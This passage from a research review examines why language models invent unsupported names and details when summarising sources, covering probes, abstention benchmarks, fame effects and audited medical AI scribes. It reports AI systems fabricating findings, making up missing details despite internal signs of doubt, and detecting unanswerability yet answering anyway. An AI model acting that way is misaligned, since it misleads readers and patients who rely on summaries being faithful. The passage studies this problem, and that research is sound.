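The researchers trained a small network to determine from the activity of the circuit's parts when the model should abstain. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions left unanswered fell from 32% to 13%. A network of the same size that used randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit had an average accuracy of 69%, so the circuit contains useful information that the model's first word doesn't reflect.

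The benefit was much smaller when the passage lacked the answer. Accuracy and recall figures for the test half of each dataset imply that the network cut unsupported answers from about 35% to 8% on KUQ, but only from about 42% to 39% on SQuAD 2.0. Nearly all the improvement on SQuAD 2.0 came from answering more of the answerable questions. This is discouraging for speaker names, where the aim is to abstain when the transcript doesn't name the speaker.

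In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what a model detects and what it does. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a probe could separate real from invented names perfectly. Adding the average difference between the two groups to the model's activity made it decline less often and make up more answers, the opposite of the expected effect.

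The researchers also compared a direction that detects invented names with one that produces refusals. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12. A push along the detecting direction therefore moves the model's activity only 12% as far along the refusal direction. But Galeone and colleagues found similarly low values for behaviour that was easy to steer, so the failed steering is better evidence than the cosine of a gap between detection and refusal. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, likewise describes a model whose representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to abstain.

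When Galeone and colleagues amplified an unknown-name feature up to 50 times, refusals didn't change. This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, who got Gemma 2 2B to decline almost everything by strengthening one feature. The most likely reason for the difference is that Galeone's feature was in layer 22, while the best ones in Ferrando's study were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found important fact-carrying heads in layers 18 and 20, so a signal in layer 22 may come too late.

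The gap between detecting and refusing isn't fixed. Galeone and colleagues rotated the model's detecting direction 15 degrees towards its refusing direction and steered the model with the result. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", and the model wrongly refused roughly one of the 55 questions about real things.

### Signals while a model writes a summary

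A few studies have looked for internal signals of unsupported content in longer texts, including summaries. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had the now outdated Llama 2 13B summarise news articles. Annotators marked the words in the summaries that the articles contradicted or didn't support, and the researchers trained probes to find those words from the model's activity.

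Unsupported additions counted as errors even when they were true, which is the right standard for invented names. On two of the study's three writing tasks, the probes matched or beat an expert annotator at marking the unsupported words. But probes trained on one task worked poorly on another, so a probe for podcast summaries would probably need to be trained on annotated podcast summaries.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features instead of probes. They chose the features that were most informative about whether an answer contradicted or went beyond its source, and combined them into a detector. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 on answers by two Llama 2 models. Changing the source changed the features' activity, which suggests they respond to the source and not only to how the answer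 sounds. The detector can also highlight individual words, including names, that are likely unsupported.

Both methods read the model's activity at a word it has already produced. They could flag "Jane Goodall" after it appears, but they don't show that a usable warning existed before the model chose "Jane". The commit-abstain margin, by contrast, measures the choice before the first word.

Another approach measures how much the model attends to the source as it writes. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) turns this into a score for each sentence of a clinical summary. An AI judge found that about 38% of the summary passages from each of two models lacked full support. The 20 lowest-scoring passages were all among them, which is far too many to be luck. But each model produced more than 1,000 faulty passages, so this result is little evidence of how well the score works on the rest.

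Attention patterns could also make a wrong speaker name look well grounded in the transcript. A model that invents "Goodall" would probably attend strongly to "Gombe" and "chimpanzees" before writing the name, and a misattributed "Maria" would be copied directly from the transcript.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is the study that deals most directly with names, though it checks them against the world instead of a source text. The researchers asked models for long answers with as many specific details as possible, including people's names. A second model searched the web to label each name, date or citation as real or made up, and the researchers trained probes on those labels. The best probes caught about 70% of the made-up items while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones.

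Such a probe might catch an invented "Elena Vasquez", but it would be unlikely to flag a real name such as "Jane Goodall". Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to detect false links between real people and events, or conflicts with a supplied source.

They also found that probes trained on short trivia answers did worse on long texts, with an AUROC about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long texts. Probes trained on long texts did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the commit-abstain results to summaries, because those results come from the first word of an answer and a speaker's name usually comes later.

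The margin would need a new definition for summaries. Readers don't expect "I don't know" in the middle of a summary, and the current definition counts "an unnamed guest" as an answer because it begins with "an". Researchers could treat "a" and "an" as abstaining words instead. In the earlier illustration, after "In this episode, Maria interviews", "Jane" had a probability of 40% and "a" had 27%. A difference in scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of probabilities, so the margin would be ln(40/27), or about +0.4 in favour of a name. But the first word still wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model will name the speaker, because "a" could also begin "a conversation with Jane Goodall".

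## How the fame of the speaker and the topic changes the error

A model is likely to guess "Jane Goodall" as the speaker in the Gombe interview partly because she is famous and partly because so much text exists about the chimpanzees there. Researchers tend to use "popularity" for both, and sometimes also for how common a name is, but the three affect invented names in different ways.

A speaker's fame is how often the training text mentions the person actually talking. A topic's coverage is how much of that text is about the topic. A common name, such as "Maria", is one that many people have, so it may not identify anyone in particular. The full name "Jane Goodall" is uncommon and nearly always refers to one person.

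A model summarising an anonymous transcript can read about the topic but doesn't know who the speaker is. The speaker's fame therefore can't make it readier to give a name, unless the transcript contains details or wording that it associates with that person. Coverage of the topic mainly affects whether the model gives a name from memory, and the speaker's fame mainly affects whether that name is right:

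wrong names = names given from memory × share of those names that are wrong

Fame could make each guessed name more likely to be right and still increase the number of wrong names. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model names the guest in 40 of 100 anonymous interviews about well-covered topics and in 5 of 100 about obscure ones. If 70% of the names are right for the well-covered topics and 20% for the obscure ones, the model gives 12 wrong names for the well-covered topics and 4 for the obscure ones. All 45 names would count as invented, including the 29 correct ones.

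### Naming the author of a quote

The best evidence on how often models volunteer a wrong name comes from tests with quotes rather than transcripts. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short quotes without their authors' names, in a test called AttriBench. They measured each author's fame by the number of Google results for the author's name.

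One prompt required the model to identify the quote's author, and another required a brief summary of the context in which someone wrote the quote. The second, indirect prompt resembles a request to summarise an anonymous recording, because a name would be useful but the model can answer without one.

The paper reports how often each model named the right author and how often it named nobody, so the remaining replies must contain a wrong name. The table gives the results for 7,964 quotes, split equally between Black and White men and women. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

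| Model and prompt | No name | Right name | Wrong name | Share of names that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, asked for the author | 13% | 27% | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1, asked for the context | 58% | 13% | 29% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5, asked for the author | 11% | 23% | 67% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2.5, asked for the context | 34% | 16% | 49% | 75% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

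GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for about 29% of the quotes, and Kimi-K2.5, an open model from China, did so for about 49%. On a second set of quotes, by Asian, Black, Latino and White authors, the rates were 32% and 52%.

The last column is more surprising because both models gave far fewer names when the prompt didn't ask for one, but those names were wrong just as often. If the models had mainly left out low-confidence names, the share of wrong names should have fallen. Berman and colleagues emphasise that models often leave out an author they could name. That seems right, but these models left out right and wrong names in about the same proportion.

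When the prompt asked for the author, accuracy rose with the author's fame in every model, most clearly in the best ones. Part of this rise may come from guessing. A model that recognised none of the quotes but always named a famous author would sometimes be right about famous authors and never about obscure ones. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer a quote's author from the kind of thing that person would say. A model that names Goodall from an anonymous transcript is making the same sort of inference.

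The paper doesn't give the fame results for the indirect prompt or show how fame affected the number of wrong names. It is therefore good evidence that fame makes a name more likely to be right, but it doesn't establish whether fame also makes a model more likely to give a name.

The wrong-name rates themselves shouldn't be applied to podcasts. The quotes had only 5 to 30 words, while an hour of conversation contains many more clues. The researchers also switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it and asked for one-sentence answers. A published quote may be in the training text next to its author's name, which is rarely true of a private meeting. The software that searched the replies looked for anything resembling an author's name, so a few of the "wrong" names may be people the model mentioned for another reason.

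The number of Google results for a name is also an imperfect measure of fame because it includes results for everyone with that name. An unknown author who shares a name with a celebrity gets the celebrity's results. The researchers compared the Google numbers with counts of each name in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found strong correlations (0.85 and 0.77). This is some evidence that the measure reflects what models read, but the Dolma counts also combine people who share a name.

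Fame didn't explain all the differences between authors. Berman and colleagues matched the groups on fame, yet GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotes by White men and 64% of those by Black women. Across the 11 models, the average gap between these two groups was 15 percentage points. Ten of the models were also significantly more accurate on quotes by White men than on those by any other group.

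The gaps narrowed a lot when the prompt included the quote's author among five retrieved examples. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author about 4% of the time, with little difference between Black and White men and women. GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight OpenAI model, still failed on 15% of the quotes by White men and 26% of those by Black women.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap is that models guess White men more often when unsure. If so, White men would also receive more of the mistaken credit, but the paper doesn't report whose names the models gave wrongly.

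### Rare facts and famous wrong answers

Researchers had linked popularity to accuracy well before AttriBench. In 2022, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues) and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues) found that models answer questions more accurately when the required knowledge appears more often in text. Both papers concern questions that have an answer, and they explain when a model is likely to know it, but not which wrong answer it gives when it doesn't.

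In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now old, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, measured by how many languages had a Wikipedia page about them. Another 20% to 40% appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, as when a model named a film's producer instead of its director.

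The evidence that models fall back on famous names is weaker for people than for places. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, its median answer had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right one, so it was probably guessing big cities. But when it got a film's director wrong, the median director it named had pages in only 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a different paper from the one by Kalai and colleagues, used questions about scientists to test more directly whether models simply prefer famous people. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what such a preference would produce. One Claude setting was wrong on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. The paper attributes the errors to particular associations, such as a scientist's institution,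 field or awards, which can outweigh a detail in the question that rules that scientist out.

In the Gombe interview, Goodall's link with Gombe therefore matters more than her fame. A model would be less likely to guess a famous primatologist who had never worked there. Fame still matters because people write more about the work of famous scientists, which gives models more such links to learn.

Fame also changes the kind of mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by the popularity of each question's subject. It also separated wrong answers that came from a real association in the model's memory from those that didn't.

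| Popularity of the subject | Right | Wrong, from a real association | Wrong, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model made about half as many errors on the most popular subjects, but 29% of those errors came from a real association, compared with 1% on the least popular. Naming Jane Goodall when the guest was somebody else would be an error of this kind, and readers are less likely to notice it than a name with no connection to Gombe.

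### When the supplied text is silent

A summariser's memory affects the summary only if the model uses it to override the source or to fill a gap. Most research has studied the first case, where memory and source contradict each other. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false one-sentence document, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and asked about the same fact. Four of the models followed the document at least 94% of the time, however popular the subject was. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% for popular ones.

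Popularity mattered more if the model had answered from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then accepted the new document for 95% of obscure subjects but only 72% of popular ones, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost the same. Suppose a chatbot has named Goodall as the guest, and the user then supplies a programme page listing someone else. If this result carries over to speaker names, the chatbot would be less likely to drop "Goodall" than a little-known name.

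Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a less consistent effect in 31 open models. They used prompts such as one that falsely stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. In 17 of the models, the remembered answer, learned in training, was clearly more common for countries that appear often in text. The effect was absent in two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because they were trained on enough text to learn even rarely mentioned countries well. The wording of the question could matter far more than the country, changing how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital by as much as 95 percentage points.

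But an anonymous transcript simply doesn't mention Jane Goodall, rather than contradicting the guess that she is the speaker. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, compared contradiction with missing information and found that models behaved very differently in the two cases. They took 995 of the people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia and put each name into short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant facts. The models had to label the person's occupation, age and country using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise answer that they couldn't tell.

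None of the three models tested chose the remembered fact when the text contradicted it. When the text didn't give the occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they couldn't determine it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation in 17% of cases, the age bracket in 15% and the country in 7%. Given a sentence about Sheryl Crow liking long walks and keeping a small vegetable garden, it labelled her an entertainer. It never did this for made-up names in the same texts.

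This is the clearest evidence that fame can make a model more likely to fill a gap from memory. It also separates the effect of fame from that of common names, since sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect. A celebrity's full name with one letter changed triggered a remembered label about 1% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupation for 31% of people who had attracted steady attention on Wikipedia over the year, but for only 7% of those whose page views came in a single one-month spike. People with long careers presumably appear in more of the training text. Total page views had no clear effect, but everyone in the study was famous, so it can't show what happens with people who are only slightly known.

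Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in from memory or guessed, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. Naming a speaker would be much harder. Wang and Song supplied a name and asked for facts about the person, and a famous full name such as Sheryl Crow is usually enough to tell the person's occupation. A summariser has to work from facts to a name, and knowing that someone is a musician leaves thousands of candidates. Gombe and termite fishing narrow the field far more than that, but not to one person.

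The prompt could strengthen the effect. Promising a bonus for every specific label raised the share of remembered occupations from 17% to 29%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it to 26%, even though its apparent purpose was to encourage care. GPT-5.6 Luna may have taken accuracy to mean being right about the celebrity rather than the text.

Familiar content can also help a model read a document. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones and asked the same questions about both versions. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the answer depended on a replaced detail, with drops of up to 15.7%. Their wrong answers on these versions were rarely the answers from the originals. Memory seems to have helped by making the real documents easier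 to work with.

Some of the questions asked for information missing from the document, which is similar to asking for a speaker's name when the transcript is anonymous. If familiar topics encourage guessing, models should decline such questions more often in the fictitious version. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, declined about 4 percentage points more often on questions that needed reasoning. But the version that reasons before answering declined 5.5 points less often, and GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. These results give little support to the idea that a famous topic by itself makes models fill gaps.

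### Obscure topics and things that don't exist

When a topic is obscure, a model has few associations with it, so it becomes more likely to produce a generic label or a default name than the name of a real person. Tests with things that don't exist show that models differ a lot in whether obscurity makes them more cautious.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 plausible terms and titles by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no match in the Dolma corpus, so any information a model gives about them is made up. Six widely used small models made up information in 7% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73% (Gemma 3 12B) of their replies. Llama had the lowest rate, but it also declined more questions about real things.

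The models did better when a question left open whether something existed. On average, the six models wrongly treated a nonexistent thing as real in 16% of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33% when asked what it meant. For made-up terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 3% to 35%. Asking "Who is the guest?" is more like asking what something means than asking whether it exists.

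Jung and Gonen also compared how often models declined to answer questions about these made-up things and about real ones. Across models and question types, the rate for made-up things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.755) and weakly with the rate for common ones (0.322). So the benchmark gives a reasonable picture of how models handle obscure subjects in general, but it doesn't cover people. The made-up names belong to events, works, places and technical terms, and the models had no source to read.

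Speech recognition could produce similar cases by accident. If a recogniser garbles a technical term in a talk on a niche subject, the transcript may contain a plausible term for something that doesn't exist, and a summariser like Gemma might explain it anyway.

Declining to answer didn't always prevent an error. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which a model had declined, and 11 still contained false information about something related. Similarly, a summary could avoid inventing a speaker's name but still include unsupported content, as in "an unnamed guest who trained under Jane Goodall".

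### Famous and obscure topics in summaries

It is unclear whether anyone has tested how a topic's fame affects summaries while keeping the rest of the source the same. *From Single to Multi* (2024) has the nearest comparison, in which models summarised sets of documents. On average, at least 20% of the content in each model's summaries was unsupported when the documents were news stories, and at least 52% when they were everyday conversations. The news was largely about celebrities and well-known companies such as Twitter.

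This could mean that obscure topics lead to more unsupported content, the opposite of what the Gombe example suggests, but the two collections differ in more than fame. Conversations with several participants are harder to follow than news articles, and the figures cover all unsupported content, of which speaker names would be a small part. A model could make more mistakes about an ordinary conversation and still be less likely to name a celebrity as one of the participants.

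Older work on news summaries shows that how well a topic is covered depends on which texts a model has learned from. To find where a summariser learned its true but unsupported details, Cao and colleagues compared two versions of a gap-filling model, one trained on BBC articles and the other on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Many of the true additions had a high probability only under the BBC-trained version. Those additions appeared about 2.2 times on average in the ten most similar BBC training articles, and 0.8 times in the ten most similar articles from the other collection.

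A person little known to the public can still be an easy guess for a model trained on articles about them. This might matter for a company that trains a summariser on its own past meetings. The model could name the head of a small department as the speaker whenever an unlabelled voice talks about that department's work.

The table sets out what these findings suggest for an anonymous recording when nothing supplied with it names the speaker.

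| Speaker and topic | Example | Expected error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous speaker, famous topic | Jane Goodall on Gombe | The model often gives a name. It is often right, but still invented | Partly measured: accuracy rises with fame for quotes, and one model in three filled gaps about celebrities |
| Unknown speaker, famous topic | A field assistant on Gombe | The model often gives the famous person's name, which is wrong | Inference from wrong answers in question answering |
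| Famous speaker, obscure topic | Jane Goodall on a village's drains | The model has little reason to think of Goodall, so it uses a generic label or a wrong name | Inference |
| Unknown speaker, obscure topic | A plumber on the same drains | The model uses a generic label or a default name. Any full name is almost certainly wrong | Partly measured: rare facts and things that don't exist, but not speakers |

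The field assistant is probably the worst case. The model may name Goodall as often as if she were the guest. The assistant would then lose the credit, and Goodall would be credited with things she never said. This case may also be common, since far more people talk about a famous subject than become well known for their work on it.

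## Whether models keep to the source and say when it is silent

Most grounding tests check whether a model keeps to a supplied text, but not whether it detects that something is missing, because their writers choose requests that the text can answer. A few tests include requests for something the text lacks, and the best recent models nearly always abstain when asked directly for the missing item. There is much less evidence about how models handle missing details when they summarise a long source.

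### Summaries of subtopics the documents don't cover

*From Single to Multi*, the 2024 study of summaries of several documents, includes the test most like summarising an anonymous recording. The researchers gave five models sets of news articles or everyday conversations and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the general theme but none of the documents discussed it. The researchers told the models to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant, which made abstaining easy and presumably easy to count.

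GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in 79% of cases with conversations, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B did best, abstaining in 71% of cases with news articles. All five models are now outdated, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

The models abstained less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations. This may matter for long recordings, because a model has to check the whole transcript to establish that nobody says a speaker's name. A longer transcript also probably contains more names that the model could mistake for the right one.

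The summaries of absent subtopics weren't necessarily made up. In the main part of the study, a bullet point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the annotated points on the requested subtopic, even if it truthfully reported something else in the documents. The researchers checked over 700 points by hand and found that most errors were failures to follow the instructions, such as off-topic or repeated points, or statements too general to be useful. The high average hallucination rates therefore overstate how much the models invented. In the Gombe interview, the equivalent of an off-topic point would be calling the interviewer "Maria".

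Newer models do much better on a related task. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) used 204 questions and very long inputs to test whether models fabricate evidence for a metric that the target document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 reached 98.1% accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 reached 100% in an "agentic" set-up, which presumably let it search the text with tools.

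A score of 81% means about ten times as many errors as a score of 98%. But even 81% is better than any of the 2024 results on absent subtopics. Part of the improvement may come from the task, because a question about one metric draws more attention to missing information than a request for a summary does.

### Scores for keeping to a document

Two leaderboards regularly compare how well models keep to a source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, the Grounding part of a Google benchmark. Human writers paired documents of up to 32,000 tokens with requests for answers, summaries or rewrites. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and the model is instructed to use only the document it is given.

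The writers chose requests that the document could answer, so the source is never supposed to be silent on the main point. One request is to name the famous economists mentioned in a text about economic systems. A model would fail if it added an economist from memory or declined to answer.

Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge every reply. A reply passes if the document supports every claim that needs support, and the score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Replies that don't properly address the request count as failures, so a model can't score well by writing something short and vague. The table gives some of the scores from December 2025.

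| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

By March 2026 GPT-5.2 was in the lead with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

It would be natural to conclude that the best models add something unsupported to a quarter of their replies. The true rate is probably lower, because the judges reject many sound replies. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 replies. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

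| Judge | Grounded replies wrongly failed | Ungrounded replies correctly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |

If the judges made errors at the same rates on a model that never went beyond its documents, they would pass 83% and 73% of its replies, giving it a score of about 78%. The leading scores are not far below that.

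By the same reasoning, a model that added something unsupported to every reply would score about 42%. But o3 scored lower, so either many of its replies didn't address the request or the judges' error rates differ between models. The scores are reasonable for ranking models whose results are far apart, but they don't measure how often a model goes beyond its source.

The other leaderboard, which tests only summarisation, belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported content. Models must summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law, using only the information in each article and without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection software gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

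When the current version started in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates tended to rise with article length and complexity.

These rates also depend on hallucination-detection software, which makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limitations of existing detection methods and introduce another, which gives a language model examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

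Vectara's prompt tells a model to reply only "I am unable to summarize this text" if missing or insufficient content prevents it from summarising the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports separately how often each model answered. The prompt has no instruction for a text that is clear apart from one missing name. A model can still write "an unnamed guest", and the detector should accept it, but making up a name in one such summary counts against a model no more than getting a date wrong.

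### Why a low rate can hide invented names

An overall error rate is an average over all the documents in a test:

overall rate = share of documents with a missing name × error rate on those + share of other documents × error rate on those

Suppose that 2% of documents leave an important person unnamed, and that a model makes up a name in 48% of these, the upper bound from the Californian council meetings. Suppose also that it makes other errors in 3% of the remaining documents. If we ignore other errors in the first group, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 48% + 0.98 × 3%, or 3.9%.

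A second model that makes errors in 3% of each group has an overall error rate of 3.0%. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on most FACTS scores, about 2 points either way. But when summarising podcasts in which nobody says a name, the first model would invent one in 48% of its summaries and the second in at most 3%.

The 2% is a guess, but the true share is probably low. News stories and court documents normally name the people they quote, and many of the other texts hardly involve people. Vectara prints extracts from two of its articles, one of which is from a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

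The other extract is closer to an anonymous recording. An unnamed writer describes having panic attacks since the age of 19 and quotes a psychiatrist, Carolyn Rodriguez. A careful summary would call the writer "the author", but a model could mistakenly attribute the panic attacks to Rodriguez. It is less likely to invent a name here, because the subject doesn't suggest any one person.

A leaderboard could measure this directly by reporting a separate rate for documents that leave someone unnamed. It could use the same models and detection software, but the documents would need labels showing who is unnamed.

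### What models add to documents that name their people

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked at what kind of unsupported content models add to well-sourced material. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They gave 10, 100 or all 300 documents to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents, and asked each tool five questions. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point details of particular court cases.

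One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found unsupported content in 12. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. These figures are rough because there were only 10 to 15 responses per tool and a single annotator. Hagar and colleagues describe them as directional.

The tools' errors were mostly confident but unsupported remarks about the documents themselves, for example that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". The tools also fabricated several quotations, but they mostly didn't invent people, organisations or numbers.

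This is only somewhat encouraging about names, because the documents were full of them and the tools rarely had to supply a missing one. The tools did guess who the intended readers were, which documents seldom state. An anonymous transcript similarly lacks the speaker's name, so the study does not rule out frequent invention where names are missing.

The tools also dropped attributions that the documents gave. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact that TikTok was dangerous. Some responses used phrases such as "is seen as" without specifying who held the view. Hagar and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for journalists, who need to know the source of a claim to judge how much to trust it.

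Dropping an attribution is in a sense the opposite of inventing a speaker's name, and a summary can do both. If a summary of the Gombe interview stated that the chimpanzees kept their distance for months, without mentioning that a guest had said so, it would contain no invented name, but it would present one person's recollection as established fact. A test that only counted names would score this summary higher than one that said "Goodall recalls", although "an unnamed guest recalls" is better than either.

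### Invented findings in medical notes

The government of Ontario, Canada, tested "AI scribes", commercial programs that record a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes, before approving 20 suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the results.

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every supplier the same two simulated recordings of appointments. Medical professionals from two health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete, and the auditor reviewed their comments. The recordings might not mention things that a medical note often contains, so this test resembles anonymous recordings more closely than the FACTS benchmark does.

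Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated information. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, when nobody in the recording had discussed either. Others added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy.

The 45% is a share of systems, not of notes. If each system produced one note per recording, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained fabricated information. Two recordings are too few to show how the systems would perform across ordinary appointments.

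The rate in real use could be higher. The suppliers produced the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. They also risked little by submitting inaccurate notes, because accuracy counted for only about 4% of the available points and a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved.

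The auditor doesn't explain why the systems invented findings. One plausible reason is that medical notes follow a fixed pattern, in which a physical examination usually comes with a result. "No masses found" often appears there, much as a guest's name often follows "Maria interviews".

Other errors were more common than fabrication. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, although some of these may have been speech-recognition errors, since drug names are easy to mishear. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. A system that leaves out a lot has fewer chances to invent things, so the fabrication rate alone would be a poor way to choose between systems.

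The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute, replied that the inaccuracies were a manageable risk as long as buyers were disciplined and people reviewed the notes. That seems reasonable for a doctor who was in the room and knows whether anyone examined the patient for masses. But at the time of the audit, the province's guidelines asked doctors to review the notes, and the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. Review is also a weaker safeguard for someone who reads a podcast summary and hasn't heard the podcast.

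### Whether newer models abstain more

Researchers disagree about whether progress in AI makes models better at abstaining. The most pessimistic large study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgements matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

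Kirichenko and colleagues call one group of questions "underspecified context" because the text or situation lacks a key detail. "Who is speaking?" is such a question when a transcript is anonymous, since including the names would make it answerable. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion. Training a model to reason step by step made it worse at abstaining. Two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often made up the missing details and then gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts.

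*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem had no solution, but failed to abstain. This fits other evidence that a model can detect a missing answer and still respond as if it had one.

The problem may come from how models are trained. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each stage of instruction tuning. The training improved abstention overall, but it helped little when the context lacked a detail. The last stage, which rewards answers that software can check as correct, made abstention worse. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such rewards encourage guessing.

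Current models may do better than these results suggest. The Llama comparison looked at model size, but newer models also differ in their training, so they could be better at abstaining even if size makes no difference. The two reasoning models were early ones, made by giving existing models extra training.

The FACTS scores don't show a consistent effect of reasoning either. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 45.6% on grounding. Among the OpenAI models that do, o3 scored 36.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.6%.

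Some of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of abstention as one. A model can abstain because it doesn't know a fact, or because the supplied text doesn't state it. GPT-5-mini left many short factual questions blank because it didn't know the answers, which doesn't show that it would leave an anonymous speaker unnamed. In AbstentionBench, leading models did well on questions nobody knows the answer to, but struggled with the other groups, including questions with missing context.

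Another part of the FACTS benchmark, in which models answer factual questions using web search, also suggests that the two abilities are separate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each declined to answer about 13% of those questions, but on grounding GPT-5.1 scored 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74%.

The two kinds of abstention can conflict when a model names speakers. A model that declines only when it is unsure of the facts would name Goodall more readily as it learned more about Gombe, even if the source did not name her.

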